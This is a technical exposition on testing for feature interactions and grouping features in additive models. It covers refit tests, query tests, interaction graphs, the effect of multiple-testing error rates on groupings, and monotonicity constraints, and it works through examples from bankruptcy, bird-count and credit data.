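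Sorokina and colleagues therefore use additive groves, a method from *Additive Groves of Regression Trees* (Sorokina, Caruana and Riedewald, 2007). A grove is a sum of a few large trees. Training starts with very small trees and gradually grows them, repeatedly refitting each one to the error left by the others, so different trees learn different additive parts of the function. The final model averages many groves (100 in the 2008 experiments), each trained on a random resample of the data.

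To forbid an interaction between $x_i$ and $x_j$, the algorithm trains two candidates for each tree, one without $x_i$ and one without $x_j$, and keeps the one that predicts better on data left out of the resample. A and B from the example above can both contribute, as long as they are in different trees. To forbid a $K$-way interaction, the algorithm trains $K$ candidates for each tree, each without a different one of the $K$ features.

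The interaction score is the difference in root mean squared error (RMSE) between the two models, divided by the standard deviation of the outcome:

$$I_{ij} = \frac{\text{RMSE}(R_{ij}) - \text{RMSE}(F)}{\text{SD}(y)}.$$

Suppose the features in the running example, $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and each model fits as well as its form allows. The restricted model for $x_2$ and $x_3$ can reproduce only $x_1$, which accounts for one fifth of the variance, so the score is $\sqrt{4/5} \approx 0.89$. If all the means are 3, the score drops to $\sqrt{4/77} \approx 0.23$, although the function is the same. The refit test thus measures how much the interaction matters for prediction in this population.

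Sorokina and colleagues train the unrestricted model ten times with different random seeds to allow for randomness in training. They count an interaction as significant if its score exceeds three standard deviations of those ten results. If the restricted model varies as much as the unrestricted one and the variation is normal, about 1% of non-interacting pairs will pass this threshold by chance. This is harmless for 28 pairs but produces about a dozen false interactions among 1,225.

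They tried the test on 1,000 training points from a ten-variable formula. After they removed two variables with little or no influence, 28 pairs remained, eight of which interact. The test detected six of the eight, five of them clearly, and none of the other 20 pairs passed the threshold. Both missed interactions involved a variable with a narrow range.

In data on House Finch sightings in the northeastern United States, the test showed that year interacts with latitude and longitude. The result surprised the researchers until they considered an eye disease that had spread slowly through the finch population during that decade, changing the effect of location from year to year.

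### Empty regions and noisy data

Sorokina and colleagues also showed how gaps in the data can distort the results of a query test. They fitted a rule-based model to the additive function $x_1^3 + x_2^3$ and computed an interaction score from its average predictions. The score was 0.024 when the data filled the square from −10 to 10. It rose to 0.082 when they removed all points with both features positive, because the score still depended on the model's predictions there. In a similar experiment with $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, the query method reported an interaction in three of five data sets, even after a correction for this problem, while the refit test reported none.

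The same thing happened with real data. In *Detecting and Interpreting Variable Interactions in Observational Ornithology Data*, Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues (2009) studied bird counts from the prairies east of the Rocky Mountains. For the Western Meadowlark, a plot of the model's average predictions showed a strong interaction between roads and cultivated land, but a model without the interaction predicted equally well. The score was −0.00009, below the threshold of 0.0005.

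These data were so noisy that the best models were only 2% to 5% more accurate than predicting the average count every time. Noise also shrinks the score. An interaction that explains 1% of the variance gives a score of 0.1 if the unrestricted model is perfect, but only about 0.005 if that model's error is 0.974 times the baseline error, as it was for the Horned Lark. Overfitting makes the comparison even less stable, so Sorokina and colleagues recommend using models slightly simpler than the most accurate one, with at least six to eight trees per grove.

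Sorokina and colleagues also kept the original counts instead of taking their logarithms, as ecologists usually do, because the test would then have been for additive structure in the logarithm. They gave errors on large counts less weight, which imitates how the logarithm treats errors without changing which features interact.

### A separability matrix for bankruptcies

Chen and Ye (2022) apply the refit test to neural networks in *Generalized Gloves of Neural Additive Models*. The restricted model is the sum of two networks, one without $x_i$ and one without $x_j$. They record the accuracies in a separability matrix, with the unrestricted model's on the diagonal and each restricted model's in the cell for its pair. If the two accuracies differ by less than a tolerance $\varepsilon$, they conclude that the pair does not interact.

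In one example, Chen and Ye use financial ratios to predict which Polish companies will go bankrupt. They first used a selection procedure, which showed that 31 of the 34 features needed only a linear term. This reduced the number of pairs to test from 561 to three. The other three features were operating profit divided by financial expenses ($x_{17}$), the logarithm of total assets ($x_{19}$) and operating expenses divided by total liabilities ($x_{22}$). They measure accuracy by the AUC, the probability that the model gives a random bankrupt firm a higher risk than a random surviving one.

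| Model | AUC | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0.913 | |
| $x_{17}$ and $x_{22}$ separated | 0.881 | 0.032 |
| $x_{17}$ and $x_{19}$ separated | 0.908 | 0.005 |
| $x_{19}$ and $x_{22}$ separated | 0.910 | 0.003 |

With any tolerance between 0.005 and 0.032, $x_{17}$ and $x_{22}$ share a group and $x_{19}$ is in its own group. Chen and Ye leave the tolerance to the user. A company looking for mispriced houses might choose a small tolerance, while a researcher who wants a simple explanation of the housing market might choose a large one.

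They justify testing pairs with an "additive separability theorem", which assumes that the features split into two disjoint sets $U$ and $V$, with $x_i$ in $U$ and $x_j$ in $V$. The restricted form for $x_i$ and $x_j$ is then supposed to exist if and only if $f$ is a function of $U$ plus a function of $V$.

The theorem is true only if it assumes that $f$ already separates along $U$ and $V$, which is what the test is meant to find, so its conclusion adds nothing. If $U$ and $V$ can be any two sets, the theorem is false. For example, $\sin(x_1+x_2) + x_1x_3$ has the restricted form for $x_2$ and $x_3$, but it does not separate along any two disjoint sets of features. Only one direction holds in general. If $f$ separates along $U$ and $V$, every pair with one feature in each set has the restricted form. Two features that interact must therefore share a group, but two that don't interact may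 still have to. The algorithm avoids this mistake because it also groups features that interact only through others.

### Why the derivative test missed the interaction

Chen and Ye also computed the unrestricted network's Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and combined its entries over all firms. The interaction between $x_{17}$ and $x_{22}$ did not stand out. About three quarters of the values of $x_{17}$ are below 10, but the largest is 2,040,800. A derivative measures change per unit, and a one-unit change that matters for a typical firm is negligible for a firm with a ratio in the thousands.

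Standardizing the feature would not solve the problem. The largest value alone raises the standard deviation to at least about 24,000, so the whole range from 0 to 10 would shrink to at most about 0.0004 standard deviations.

The pattern is visible when the firms are divided into ten equal groups by each feature. In the top tenth of $x_{17}$, firms with low values of $x_{22}$ went bankrupt exceptionally often. The fitted model has the same pattern, with risk rising with $x_{22}$ for most firms but falling with it in the top tenth of $x_{17}$. Because the effect changes direction, no change of output scale could remove the interaction. A four-point test with steps between quantiles might well have detected it too. The failure is therefore a reason to distrust derivatives in raw units, but it is little evidence about queries in general.

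### Sampling error

The data contain only 271 bankruptcies among 7,027 firms. Chen and Ye hold out a fifth of the firms for testing and a fifth of the rest for choosing the groups, so the held-out sets contain about 54 and 43 bankruptcies. When one class is this rare, the standard error of an AUC of $A$ depends almost entirely on the number $n$ of rare cases:

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{2A^2}{1+A} - A^2\right)}.$$

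For $A = 0.913$, the standard error is 0.027 with 54 bankruptcies and 0.030 with 43. The loss of 0.032 used to identify the interaction is therefore about one standard error of a single AUC, and the other two losses are far smaller.

Both models score the same firms, which makes the comparison more precise than this. An unusual set of bankruptcies tends to raise or lower both AUCs together. If their errors have correlation $r$, the standard error of the difference is $\text{SE}\sqrt{2(1-r)}$. With $\text{SE} = 0.030$, that is 0.042 for two independent samples but 0.013 for $r = 0.9$. The loss would be less than one standard error with independent samples and about 2.4 standard errors with $r = 0.9$. To estimate the standard error of the difference directly, one can resample the held-out firms many times and compute both AUCs on each resample.

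Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, build pairing into their test. For features $j$ and $k$ they train four models: one with all features, one without $j$, one without $k$ and one without both. If $\Delta$ is the increase in error from leaving features out, their score is

$$\text{iLOCO}_{jk} = \Delta_j + \Delta_k - \Delta_{jk}.$$

For independent features and squared error, removing either $j$ or $k$ loses that feature's main effect and the interaction. Removing both loses both main effects but the interaction only once, so the score isolates the interaction. Little and colleagues compute the score for each held-out observation and derive a confidence interval from the average and spread of these values.

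Such an interval treats the trained models as fixed, so it leaves out the variation from training on other data. Repeating the whole procedure on several splits shows how much the result depends on the split. In five-fold cross-validation every firm is held out once, so all 271 bankruptcies contribute and the standard error of the AUC falls to about 0.012 even before pairing. But the training sets overlap, so the five results are not independent. The ten random seeds in the 2008 study measure the variation from randomness in training, but not the variation from which firms were held out.

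The bankruptcy interaction is plausible because the raw data show a matching pattern, but a single matrix of AUCs would not establish it. The matrix also would not show that $x_{19}$ is separable, because an interaction that changes the AUC by 0.01 could easily go unnoticed.

### How correlation hides interactions

When two features are correlated, an additive model can approximate their interaction. For example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly equal, $x_1x_2$ is close to $(x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2$, which is additive.

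For standard normal features with correlation $\rho$, König and colleagues derive the best additive fit to the product. Apart from a constant, it is

$$\frac{\rho}{1+\rho^2}\left(x_1^2 + x_2^2\right).$$

We can check this by averaging over $x_2$ for a given $x_1$. The average of $x_1x_2$ is $\rho x_1^2$, and the average of $x_2^2$ is $\rho^2x_1^2 + 1 - \rho^2$, so the average of the fit is also $\rho x_1^2$ plus a constant. The difference between the product and the fit therefore cannot be predicted from $x_1$ alone or, by symmetry, from $x_2$ alone, and no additive term can improve the fit.

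The variance of the product is $1+\rho^2$, and the remainder has variance $1+\rho^2 - 4\rho^2/(1+\rho^2)$. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of the variance that the restricted model misses:

$$\left(\frac{1-\rho^2}{1+\rho^2}\right)^2.$$

The table gives this share and the resulting score $I_{12}$, first without noise and then with noise of the same variance as the product.

| Correlation | Share missed | Score without noise | Score with noise |
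|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.293 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 0.60 | 0.118 |
| 0.7 | 12% | 0.34 | 0.040 |
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 0.10 | 0.004 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the additive model is an excellent substitute as long as the features stay correlated. But when $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = -2$, it predicts about 3.9, while the product is −4. The refit test only measures whether a model needs the interaction to predict data like the sample, so an additive model that does well on it may still predict poorly in a population where the two features are less correlated.

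A third feature can also hide an interaction. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and the data also contain $x_3$, a noisy copy of $x_2$. The restricted model cannot combine $x_1$ with $x_2$, but it can combine $x_1$ with $x_3$. For standard normal features, it then leaves only $1-\rho^2$ of the variance of $x_1x_2$ unexplained, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $x_2$ and $x_3$. For $\rho = 0.9$, this share is 19%, and it falls to 3.6% if $x_1$ has an equally good copy.

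Sorokina and colleagues therefore remove features before testing until removing any other would significantly reduce accuracy. This also limits what the test can find, because forbidding one of a feature's interactions cannot reduce accuracy more than removing the feature does. The order in which the algorithm tries two near-copies determines which one it keeps, and so can affect the groups. In the bankruptcy data, Chen and Ye removed features with correlations above 0.95, which left 34 of the original 64. By the formula for normal features, an additive model could still reproduce all but 0.3% of the variance of the product of two features correlated just below that cutoff.

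Leaving out whole features, as Little and colleagues do, can also hide an interaction when the features are correlated. If two important features are strongly correlated, removing either one raises the error only a little but removing both raises it a lot, so the iLOCO score is negative. Little and colleagues treat negative scores as a useful sign of correlated features, but the effects of an interaction and a correlation on the score can also cancel out. This happens in König and colleagues' example, $X_1 + X_2 + \sqrt{6}\,X_1X_2$ with a correlation of 0.5, where the iLOCO score is $0.5 + 0.5 - 1 = 0$. The restricted model $g(x_2) + h(x_1)$ misses 26% of the variance, so the original refit test would detect the interaction easily.

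### Cost and reliability compared with query tests

A query test can examine every pair with one fitted model, while a refit test needs at least one new model per pair. In *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) say the refit approach avoids false interactions in sparse regions but call it "computationally extremely expensive". Chen and Ye accept the extra computation because financial data sets tend to be small and have few features.

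Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, measured the difference for all 1,225 pairs of 50 features. One way to obtain p-values is to simulate data sets from an additive model, refit the full model to each, and count how often the score is as large as the observed one. With $B$ refits, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$. After correction for the 1,225 tests, detecting three interactions would take about 63,000 refits, or five days on one graphics processor.

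Their own method, LENS, took about four minutes. It trains two models on separate parts of the data and queries both on a grid of quantiles. For each pair of features, it subtracts the row and column averages from a table of average predictions, which leaves the interaction. It keeps the pair only if the second model reproduces enough of the first model's pattern and the reproduced part is at least 2% as large as the spread of the predictions.

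In simulated data with three true interactions among the 1,225 pairs, LENS with boosted trees returned exactly those three in 19 of 20 runs. The iLOCO test with separately trained models also found all three, but it returned 399 pairs on average and took about half an hour per run. Most of the false positives paired two irrelevant features. The true score of such a pair is zero, but the estimate combines the errors of four separately trained models, which differ slightly for no meaningful reason. With enough held-out observations, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant.

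Little and colleagues also offer a version that needs less computation. It trains thousands of small models on random subsets of observations and features, and leaves out a feature by averaging the models trained without it. This version falsely detected interactions in every run on purely additive data. Gao and Sun's comparison did not include additive groves, whose threshold does allow for differences between training runs.

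Correlated features also caused errors in the query test, but these were false interactions rather than missed ones. Gao and Sun simulated an interaction between two features and added a copy of each, correlated with the original at 0.9. LENS with boosted trees found the true pair but added two false pairs involving the copies in 19 of 20 runs. With a neural network, it returned only the true pair in 56 of 60 runs. A refit test would be more likely to miss the true pair, since the restricted model can use the copies in place of the forbidden combination. The query test would therefore tend to make groups too large, while the refit test would tend to split them wrongly.

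Both teams also analyzed the same credit data on 30,000 Taiwanese cardholders. Chen and Ye's selection procedure kept two nonlinear features, the credit limit and the latest repayment status. Separating them lowered the AUC only from 0.764 to 0.761, so Chen and Ye concluded that there were no interactions. Gao and Sun kept about five pairs per split, but the pairs varied considerably, and only one, the latest repayment status and the latest bill, appeared in all five splits. Chen and Ye never tested that pair because their procedure had already given the bill a linear term. The loss in accuracy was small, however, as all of Gao and Sun's selected pairs together reduced the prediction error (log loss) only from 0.4312 to 0.4303.

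## Turning pairwise interactions into groups

Query tests and refit tests both produce a list of pairs that interact. To turn the list into groups, one draws an interaction graph with a node for each feature and an edge for each interacting pair. Each connected component becomes a group. A connected component contains all the features one can reach from any of its members by following edges.

Chen and Ye group features in this way. *Data-driven Kriging models based on FANOVA-decomposition* uses a similar graph to build fast approximations of slow computer simulations. It first fits a model that allows every interaction, then uses the graph to record which ones matter, and finally fits a second model with only those interactions.

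### Features that interact only through others

In the function $x_1x_3 + x_2x_3$, moving $x_1$ and $x_2$ together changes the output by $(\Delta x_1 + \Delta x_2)\,x_3$. This is the sum of their separate effects, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ do not interact. But both interact with $x_3$, because $M_{13} = \Delta x_1\,\Delta x_3$ and $M_{23} = \Delta x_2\,\Delta x_3$.

If $x_1$ had its own group, the function would have the form $g(x_1) + h(x_2, x_3)$, and $M_{13}$ would be zero. But $M_{13}$ is nonzero, so $x_1$ cannot be alone. The same argument applies to $x_2$ and $x_3$, so all three features must be in one group.

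With $x_3$ fixed at 5, the function is $5x_1 + 5x_2$, which is additive. $x_1$ and $x_2$ have to share a group only because $x_3$ varies and determines both slopes. Sun, Kirley and Halgamuge (2017) call this a conditional interaction in *A Recursive Decomposition Method for Large Scale Continuous Optimization*, and other researchers call it an indirect interaction.

Ignoring indirect interactions can make a grouping badly wrong, and the original version of differential grouping does not follow them fully. Sun and colleagues ran it on the Rosenbrock function with 1,000 variables, a chain in which each variable interacts directly only with its neighbors. It grouped 29% of the variables correctly. Methods that look for connected components grouped all of them correctly, but the correct grouping is a single group of 1,000. Sun, Li, Ernst and colleagues (2019) point out in *Decomposition for Large-scale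 Optimization Problems with Overlapping Components* that putting all linked variables together may not make the problem any smaller.

### Why the components are the finest possible groups

No valid grouping can split a connected component of the graph. Suppose $f$ is a sum of terms on disjoint groups. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are in different groups, no term contains both, so $M_{ij} = 0$ and the graph has no edge between them. Every edge therefore joins two features in the same group, so all features connected by a path are in the same group too.

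We still need to show that $f$ splits along the components. Let $C$ be one component and $D$ all the other features, so that no feature in $C$ interacts with any in $D$. We move the features of $C$ one at a time from reference values $a$ to their actual values $x_C$, and those of $D$ one at a time from $b$ to $x_D$. Combining every stage of the first sequence with every stage of the second gives a grid of points. Across each cell of the grid, only one feature of $C$ and one of $D$ change, so the cell's mixed difference is zero.

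When we add up the mixed differences of all the cells, the values at the inner points cancel. Only the four outer corners remain:

$$f(x_C, x_D) - f(x_C, b) - f(a, x_D) + f(a, b) = \sum_{i \in C}\sum_{j \in D} M_{ij} = 0.$$

So $f$ is a function of $x_C$ plus a function of $x_D$. The second function has no interactions that $f$ lacks, so the same step splits off the next component. If $c$ is a reference point for all the features and $C_1, \dots, C_k$ are the components, the result is

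$$f(x) = \sum_{r=1}^{k} f(x_{C_r}, c_{\text{rest}}) - (k-1)\,f(c).$$

Every group in a valid grouping is therefore a component or several components merged together. Pan and Zhu (2017), in *Group Additive Structure Identification for Kernel Nonparametric Regression*, also state that a unique finest grouping exists and call it the intrinsic group additive structure. The proof above uses no derivatives, so it also holds for decision trees and ReLU networks. It needs a full product domain because every point of the grid must be a possible input.

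Pairwise tests are enough here because every larger interaction contains interacting pairs. *META-ANOVA* (2024) uses this to save computation. If a pair's score is zero, the method discards, without testing, all larger interactions that contain the pair.

### A six-feature example

Sun and colleagues illustrate grouping with the function

$$f(x) = x_1^2 + (x_2-x_3)^2 + (x_3-x_4)^2 + (x_5-x_6)^2.$$

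Of the 15 pairs, only 2–3, 3–4 and 5–6 interact. The union-find algorithm uses these pairs to group the features. Each group has one member as its representative, and each feature starts in its own group. For each interacting pair, the algorithm looks up the representatives of the two features' groups. If they differ, it merges the groups and keeps one of the representatives.

| Edge processed | Representatives of features 1 to 6 | Number of groups |
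|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6 |
| 2–3 | 1, 2, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 5 |
| 3–4 | 1, 2, 2, 2, 5, 6 | 4 |
| 5–6 | 1, 2, 2, 2, 5, 5 | 3 |

The groups are $\{x_1\}$, $\{x_2, x_3, x_4\}$ and $\{x_5, x_6\}$. The algorithm only merges groups, so finding that $x_2$ and $x_4$ do not interact had no effect. An edge between them would also have had no effect once both had the same representative, so one can skip the test for any pair already in the same group.

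### Testing one feature against many

Recursive differential grouping (RDG), Sun and colleagues' method, avoids testing every pair by first testing one feature against the set of all the others, using a mixed difference between the two sets. If they don't interact, the feature gets its own group. Otherwise RDG halves the set, tests the feature against each half, and continues until it has found the individual features that interact with it. It then tests the growing group against the remaining features in the same way, to add features that interact with the first one indirectly. When no more features join the group, RDG starts again with the next ungrouped feature.

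In the six-feature example, a single test shows that $x_1$ is separate. The next test shows that $x_2$ interacts with $\{x_3, x_4, x_5, x_6\}$. Halving this set shows that $x_2$ interacts with $\{x_3, x_4\}$ but not $\{x_5, x_6\}$, and halving again shows that it interacts with $x_3$ but not $x_4$. The group $\{x_2, x_3\}$ interacts with $\{x_4, x_5, x_6\}$, and halving this set identifies $x_4$. The group $\{x_2, x_3, x_4\}$ does not interact with $\{x_5, x_6\}$, and a last test shows that $x_5$ and $x_6$ interact, so they form their own group.

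With these six features, the recursion takes 11 tests instead of 15. All the tests share the starting point and each needs three new function evaluations, so the total is 34. Testing all 15 pairs takes only 22 evaluations if the pairs share corners, as in the DG2 method.

RDG saves evaluations when there are many features. Sun and colleagues show that it needs fewer than $6n\log_2 n$ evaluations for $n$ features. For 1,000 features this is about 59,800, while the $n(n-1)/2 = 499{,}500$ pair tests need 500,501 evaluations even with shared corners. On 35 benchmark functions, nearly all with 1,000 variables, RDG used 14,700 evaluations on average and DG2 used 495,000. The bound guarantees a saving only above about 75 features, and many models in finance or medicine have fewer.

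Ren and colleagues reduce the number of evaluations further. By the grid argument above, the mixed difference for a set is the sum of those for its two halves, provided the second half is tested with the first already moved. Two new evaluations give the mixed difference for one half, and subtracting it from the mixed difference for the whole set gives the other half's without further evaluations.

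### When effects inside a set cancel

The same sum can mislead the recursion. In $x_1(x_2 - x_3)$, the feature $x_1$ interacts with both others, but with opposite signs. Moving all three features gives the mixed difference

$$\Delta x_1\,\Delta x_2 - \Delta x_1\,\Delta x_3,$$

which is zero whenever $x_2$ and $x_3$ move by the same amount. RDG moves every feature in the tested set from its lower limit to the middle of its range. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have the same range, the test finds nothing and gives $x_1$ its own group. Since $x_2$ and $x_3$ do not interact with each other, the result is three groups instead of one.

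Sun and colleagues prove that a nonzero result means some pair interacts, but a zero result at one choice of points does not rule out interactions, because the pairwise mixed differences can cancel. They cannot cancel if they all have the same sign. If the signs vary, moving each feature by a different random amount and repeating the test several times makes exact cancellation unlikely, although a partly canceled interaction may still fall below the tolerance. Sivill and Flach, who adapt the recursion to explain trained models, take both corners from randomly chosen data points.

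Refitting is another way to test whether a feature $x_i$ interacts with any member of a set $S$. In the restricted model $g(x_{\setminus i}) + h(x_{\setminus S})$, $x_i$ cannot interact with any member of $S$. Because this model is fit to the whole data set, the test does not miss an interaction just because effects cancel at four points. With independent features, it would detect the interactions in $x_1(x_2-x_3)$.

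### How errors spread

One false edge between two groups merges them, however many features they contain. The merged model can still represent the true function, but one of its terms is larger than necessary. A false edge inside a group does not change the grouping.

A missed edge splits a group only if no other path connects the two sides. When a group splits, the resulting model can no longer represent the function. How often this happens depends on which features in the group interact. Suppose each test independently misses a real interaction 20% of the time. A chain of four features stays connected only if all three of its edges are detected, which has probability $0.8^3$, or 51%. Four features that all interact with each other have six edges and stay connected 97% of the time.

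False edges are the greater danger when there are many features, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. If 50 features do not interact and every pair is tested at the 5% level, about 61 of the 1,225 pairs are expected to produce false edges. Each edge joins two features, so each feature is expected to have 2.45 false edges on average.

If the errors are independent, the false edges form a random graph, and one can calculate how many features end up in its largest component. Call this share $S$ and the average number of edges per feature $c$. A feature is outside the component if none of its edges leads into it, which has a probability of about $e^{-cS}$. Therefore

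$$S = 1 - e^{-cS}.$$

For $c = 2.45$, the solution is $S \approx 0.89$. About 44 of the 50 features end up in one group, although the correct number of groups is 50. Around four features have no false edge and stay in groups of their own.

A component of this kind appears only when $c$ is greater than 1. At the 5% level, this happens with more than 21 features, and with 100 features the largest component contains about 99% of them. *SAILS* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.05 to look for the partners of one feature of interest, and finds very few false positives in simulations with independent features. A few false partners of one feature do little harm, but the same error rate across all pairs could join most of the features into one group.

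Real tests are not independent, since they use the same data and often the same fitted model. This dependence can reduce or increase false merging. If the 61 false edges all fell among 12 features, they would merge only those 12. If one badly fitted feature seemed to interact with every other feature, its 49 edges alone would connect all 50.

### Correcting for many tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the error rate by the number of tests. For 1,225 pairs, each test must then be significant at the 0.004% level, and the probability of any false edge is at most 5%. The correction also increases the number of missed interactions. The last column of the table gives the chance of detecting an interaction whose true size is three standard errors, assuming normally distributed estimates.

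| Error rate per test | Expected false edges | False edges per feature | Real interaction detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 61 | 2.45 | 85% |
| 1% | 12 | 0.49 | 66% |
| 0.1% | 1.2 | 0.05 | 39% |
| 0.004% (Bonferroni) | 0.05 | 0.002 | 14% |

For a chain of four features with three such interactions, the correction lowers the chance of finding all three from 62% to about 0.25%. In noisy data, the uncorrected tests merge nearly all the features, while the corrected tests split real groups.

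A compromise is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported edges that are false. A rate of 10% still allows about two false edges among 20, and each could merge two large groups. It also makes sense to keep $c$ well below 1 for grouping. At the 1% level, a feature that interacts with nothing ends up in a group of about two on average.

A correction cannot help if the individual tests have the wrong error rate. *LLM GerryMandering* examines a score that compares a combination of attributes with the single attributes in it. The score is positive on average even when the attributes' effects only add. Shuffling the data to find the level expected by chance also removes the main effects that make the score positive, so the test wrongly flags many additive combinations as interactions. The Freedman–Lane method removes these false positives but does not recover the missed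 interactions.

Some groupings that look like merging errors are correct. Sun and colleagues report that RDG put all 1,000 variables of the Ackley function in one group, and they blame a tolerance that was too small. They class the function as fully separable because each variable can be optimized on its own. But the formula contains exponentials of sums over all the variables, so it is not additive, and an additive model on the function's original scale should keep all the variables in one group.

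### From one tolerance to a sequence of groupings

One can keep the strength of each interaction and raise the tolerance gradually instead of fixing it in advance. As the tolerance rises, edges disappear from the weakest to the strongest, so groups can split but never recombine. The groupings are therefore nested, from one large group at a low tolerance to separate features at a high one. For $n$ features there are at most $n$ different groupings.

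In Chen and Ye's bankruptcy data, $x_{17}$, $x_{19}$ and $x_{22}$ share a group when the tolerance is below 0.005. Between 0.005 and 0.032, $x_{19}$ is alone, and above 0.032 all three are separate. The loss from separating $x_{19}$ and $x_{22}$ is 0.003, but they stay in the same group until the tolerance reaches 0.005 because $x_{17}$ still links them.

Ren and colleagues choose the tolerance automatically. They sort the strengths and divide each one by the next smaller one. If the largest ratio is more than 1,000 times the second largest, they treat all strengths below that gap as rounding error. In their preliminary experiments, replacing 1,000 with any factor up to $10^8$ gave the same groups. Such gaps occur because Ren and colleagues evaluate the true function, in which non-interacting variables produce only rounding error. A fitted model is unlikely to have such a gap. In the bankruptcy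 data, the two ratios are 1.7 and 6.4.

Pairwise strengths can also understate how much variance a model loses by separating whole groups. For example, two sets of five independent features have 25 pairs between them. If each pair contributes 0.4% of the variance through a pairwise interaction, a tolerance of 1% removes every edge between the sets, but a model that separates them loses 10% of the variance.

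### Scoring whole groupings

Some methods avoid this problem by fitting a model for each candidate grouping and comparing the models as a whole. Accuracy alone cannot choose between them, because a model with merged groups can represent everything that the finer one can. Pan and Zhu therefore add a penalty for large groups. For a grouping with groups $u_1, \dots, u_d$ and a function $f$ that is additive over them, they minimize

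$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i - f(x_i)\bigr)^2 + \lambda\lVert f\rVert^2 + \mu\sum_{j=1}^{d}\alpha^{|u_j|}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of observations. The first part is the prediction error and the second favors smooth functions. In the third, $|u_j|$ is the number of features in a group, and $\mu$ and $\alpha$ set the strength of the penalty. The exponential form comes from a bound on how many different functions of $|u_j|$ features a smooth model can represent.

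With $\alpha = 4$, six separate features have a penalty of $6 \times 4 = 24$ (before multiplying by $\mu$). Groups of one, two and three features have a penalty of $4 + 16 + 64 = 84$, and a single group of six has a penalty of 4,096. A merger must therefore improve the fit enough to outweigh the increase in penalty, whereas in the interaction graph one significant pair is enough to merge two groups. Pan and Zhu prove that, with suitable settings, the probability of choosing the finest correct grouping approaches 1 as the sample grows.

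Finding the best grouping is difficult because there are so many candidates. Six features have 203 possible groupings, ten have 115,975 and 20 have about 52 trillion. For six features, Pan and Zhu try all 203. For larger problems, they start with all the features in one group and go through them one at a time, moving each to its own group or to another existing group if that improves the score.

They tested both searches on 100 simulated data sets for each of five functions, with very little noise. The table shows how often each search found the correct groups. The columns marked "best settings" use the values of $\mu$ and $\alpha$ that gave the most correct answers, which one could not know in practice.

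| Correct groups | All groupings, best settings | All groupings, settings chosen on validation data | Stepwise, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six single features | 100 | 59 | 99 |
| {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} | 97 | 89 | 70 |
| {2}, {1, 3}, {4, 5, 6} | 97 | 89 | 65 |
| {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| One group of six | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The stepwise search almost never found the three pairs. Pan and Zhu suggest that it may never have reached the correct grouping. A likely reason is that it moves one feature at a time. Taking $x_1$ out of the large group separates it from $x_2$ and worsens the fit, so the score improves only if the smaller penalty outweighs the worse fit. The perfect results for one group of six are also less impressive than they look, because the reported setting was $\alpha = 1$, where the penalty just counts the groups and is therefore lowest for a single group.

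In *Variable Grouping Based Bayesian Additive Regression Tree*, Su and Ding (2019) split off two features at a time. They find the feature that raises validation error most when modeled separately, then the partner that reduces this error most when modeled with it. After splitting off the pair, they repeat the search on the remaining features until splitting no longer helps. With 20 features, the first round requires 40 models, while testing every pair would require 190 refits.

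On all 12 artificial functions they tried, their method predicted better than the same kind of tree model without groups, but they do not report how often the groups were correct. The search only splits off groups of exactly two features, so in a larger model that contains $x_1x_3 + x_2x_3$, it could split off $x_3$ with only $x_1$ or only $x_2$ and would lose the other interaction.

One can also use the interaction graph to generate candidate groupings and then score them. Gradually raising the tolerance gives at most 50 groupings for 50 features, so one can fit a model for each and compare their errors on held-out data. This measures the total effect of each split on error, including the combined effect of many interactions too weak to pass a pairwise test individually. The search can still miss the correct grouping if a false edge is stronger than a real one.

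## When monotonicity requirements force features into one group

The tests so far group features when the function or the data show an interaction. Features may also need to share a group because the model must follow a rule. For example, a lender may require that a payment over 90 days late always count for at least as much as a shorter delay. In 2023 Chen and Ye showed that additive models often cannot follow such a rule, even when they predict as well as any other model.

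### Three kinds of monotonicity

Let $f$ be the predicted risk of default, $x_i$ a feature, and $z$ the remaining features. Individual monotonicity means that raising one feature never lowers the prediction: $f(x_i + c, z) \ge f(x_i, z)$ for every $c > 0$. For example, the predicted risk must not fall when the number of late payments rises.

Pairwise monotonicity compares a more important feature $x_\beta$ with a less important one $x_\gamma$. The same increase must raise the prediction at least as much in $x_\beta$ as in $x_\gamma$:

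$$f(x_\beta + c,\, x_\gamma,\, z) \;\ge\; f(x_\beta,\, x_\gamma + c,\, z).$$

The strong version requires this for all values of $x_\beta$ and $x_\gamma$, and the weak version only when $x_\beta = x_\gamma$. *Multidimensional Shape Constraints* (Gupta, Louidor and colleagues, 2020) introduced the strong version as "monotonic dominance". Chen and Ye use the strong version for severity, so another delay of over 90 days must be at least as bad as another shorter one, whatever the borrower's record. They use the weak version for timing, so a recent delay has to outweigh an old one only if the borrower has the same number of each.

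All three rules only concern which of two predictions is higher, so, unlike additivity, they hold in log-odds exactly when they hold in probability.

### One flat point is enough

In an additive model all the other terms cancel, and the pairwise rule becomes

$$f_\beta(s+c) - f_\beta(s) \;\ge\; f_\gamma(t+c) - f_\gamma(t).$$

The weak version requires this only for $s = t$, so it compares the two curves at the same value and is easy to impose. The strong version requires it for every $s$ and $t$. If the curves are differentiable, dividing by $c$ and letting $c$ shrink gives $f_\beta'(s) \ge f_\gamma'(t)$ for every $s$ and $t$. The smallest slope on the first curve must therefore be at least as large as the largest slope on the second.

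To prove Chen and Ye's proposition, suppose $f_\beta$ is flat at some point $s^*$, so $f_\beta'(s^*) = 0$. Then $f_\gamma'(t) \le 0$ for every $t$. Individual monotonicity also requires $f_\gamma'(t) \ge 0$, so $f_\gamma$ is constant and the less important feature has no effect on the additive model's output. The same argument works for counts, with steps from one count to the next in place of slopes.

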